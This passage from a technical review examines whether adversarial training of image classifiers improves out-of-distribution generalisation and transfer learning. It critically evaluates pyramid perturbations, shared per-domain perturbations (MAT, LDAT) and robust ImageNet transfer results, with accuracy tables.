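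The gains also persisted with more training data. Herrmann and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, with or without pyramid perturbations. They then fine-tuned both networks on ImageNet without adversarial examples. Pyramid pretraining raised clean accuracy from 84.4% to 85.4%, ImageNetV2 accuracy from 74.9% to 76.4% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 51.3% to 56.2%. CLIP's training data are even larger and more varied, so this result doesn't show whether models like CLIP would gain as much.

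Herrmann and colleagues say that neither their work nor AdvProp was concerned with adversarial robustness. Their pyramid perturbations are also far outside the usual l_∞ ball. The network trained with pixel perturbations is closer to a test of l_p training, but it was also trained on clean images, and we can't tell from its gains alone how well it would withstand an attack.

### One perturbation for a whole domain

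*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies domain generalisation, where a network trains on pictures from several sources or styles and must then classify pictures from another. The paper first tests ordinary adversarial training on PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and NICO (photographs grouped by the objects' surroundings). With one fixed set of training options, average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 71.1% for standard training.

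They give two reasons for the lack of improvement. First, changes of background or style are much larger than the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training, but enlarging the perturbations reduced accuracy on NICO. Second, perturbations designed separately for each picture don't distinguish the object from its background, so a large one can damage the features the network should use.

A background such as grass or snow recurs in many pictures from the same domain. Wang and colleagues therefore tried one perturbation for all the pictures in a domain. A shared perturbation has to raise the average loss over many different objects, so it can't target the details of any one of them. On NICO, training with shared perturbations maintained accuracy at perturbation sizes where training with separate ones for each picture did badly.

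They developed two versions of this idea. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) keeps k perturbations for each domain e and adds their weighted average to every picture:

$$\delta^e=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon,\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i=1.$$

At each step, MAT adjusts the perturbations and their weights to raise the loss on a batch from the domain, then trains the network on the perturbed images. Wang and colleagues mostly used values of k from 5 to 20.

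The other version, low-rank decomposed adversarial training (LDAT), limits the complexity of the shared N × N perturbation by writing it, for each colour channel, as the product of an N × l matrix and an l × N matrix. With l = 1, every row of the perturbation is a multiple of the same pattern, as in stripes or a smooth gradient. For a 224 × 224 image and l = 10, the two matrices contain 4,480 numbers per channel, compared with 50,176 in a full perturbation.

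### How large the benchmark gains are

The table shows accuracy on domains not used in training. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in the training data, but this relationship is reversed in the test data.

| Dataset | Standard | Ordinary adversarial | MAT | LDAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| OfficeHome | 62.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
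| VLCS | 74.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| NICO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 28.1% | 29.1% | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Mean | 63.9% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, MAT's advantage over standard training is about one point and LDAT's is half a point. The standard errors on individual datasets are often larger than these advantages. For example, MAT's standard error on OfficeHome is 2.1 points.

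The comparison on Colored MNIST also favours the new methods. Wang and colleagues chose the training options with data from the test domain, which would not be available in practice. They searched radii from 0.1 to 100 for MAT and LDAT but list no such search for ordinary adversarial training. The gain is plausible, because a large shared change of colour could make colour an unreliable guide to the label, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing the perturbation from the effect of the larger radius.

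It is also unclear whether the structures of MAT and LDAT matter. Any weighted average of perturbations inside an l_2 ball also lies inside that ball, so the number being averaged, k, doesn't change which shared perturbations are possible. Yet MAT's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 65.4% in the main experiment to 23.4% when k was 1,000. This is probably because the average of a thousand random starting perturbations is close to zero and each gradient step changes it very little. The evidence for sharing perturbations is therefore stronger than the evidence for using a particular number of them.

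### What the theory of shared perturbations shows

Wang and colleagues also study a linear classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. The spurious feature has size β and agrees with the label in a share p of the training data. They measure reliance on it by the ratio of its contribution to the classifier's score to that of the core feature. An earlier theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that, after standard training for time t, this ratio is at least a constant times

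$$\frac{1}{M\ln t}\,\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where M and c are positive constants that depend on the data. The expression is zero at p = 0.5, where the spurious feature is uninformative, and grows as the correlation becomes stronger. Longer training reduces it, but only slowly, because of the logarithm of t.

Wang and colleagues prove that with a shared perturbation, the corresponding lower bound doesn't always grow with p. They conclude that the classifier relies less on the spurious feature, but a smaller lower bound allows less reliance without guaranteeing it. Also, under the proof's other assumptions, the theorem's condition can hold only if the perturbation is at least about four fifths as large as the spurious feature, although Wang and colleagues describe this ratio as close to zero. The theorem therefore offers little support for using small shared perturbations.

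Shared perturbations can also take less compute. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) uses a single pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset and updates it with gradients already computed in the network's training step. In one comparison, this raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2.0 points in 26.6 hours of training, while pyramid training with a separate one-step attack on each image gained 0.6 points in 36.5 hours. With different data augmentation, the shared perturbation gained at most 0.4 points. These gains were measured on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether sharing also improves accuracy on shifted data.

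### Retraining on a new task

Mangal and colleagues list transfer learning as a separate benefit of l_p robustness, and the evidence for this benefit is stronger than for most kinds of OOD robustness. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on one task and retrain some or all of it on labelled examples of another. If we retrain a cat-and-dog classifier to recognise species of flowers, its accuracy on flowers measures how useful its features are for learning the new task, but doesn't measure how well the original classifier would do on cats and dogs photographed in another country.

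Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard ImageNet networks with networks trained against l_2 attacks on 12 new classification tasks. They used two kinds of retraining. In one, they kept the network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. In the other, they retrained every layer. They chose the best architecture for each kind of network and the best radius for the robust ones, then measured accuracy in separate training runs. Here are five of the tasks:

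| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | All layers, standard | All layers, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft types | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flower species | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had a higher average score on each of the 12 tasks, though some differences were too small to be conclusive. When Salman and colleagues retrained every layer, the robust networks still matched or beat the standard ones, but the margins were usually much smaller. Object detectors also did better when they started from the best robust network. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, so clean accuracy is not the only thing that makes features useful for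 other tasks.

Among networks trained at the same radius, higher clean accuracy still predicts better transfer. Salman and colleagues trained six architectures at l_2 radius 3, and differences in their ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in their CIFAR-10 accuracy after retraining. They conclude that robustness and accuracy each help transfer, although adversarial training increases robustness and reduces accuracy.

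The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that image resolution explains much of this difference. They enlarged the CIFAR pictures to ImageNet size before retraining, which spreads each original pixel over many new ones and leaves no fine detail, so a robust network's tendency to ignore such detail does little harm. When they shrank the pictures from the other tasks to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of the radius became similar to that on CIFAR. The largest transfer gains may therefore partly reflect how well robust networks handle blurred pictures.

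Good transfer doesn't guarantee that the retrained network will withstand a later shift. For example, Moayeri and colleagues' bird classifiers relied more on backgrounds when they used features from l_2-robust networks. When Yi and colleagues tested retrained networks on corrupted pictures, adversarial pretraining gained only one point.

In their one test of accuracy on shifted data without retraining, Salman and colleagues found that their robust ImageNet networks were more accurate than the standard ones on Stylized-ImageNet. This is an OOD gain from l_p training, on the same kind of shift where pixel perturbations helped vision transformers.
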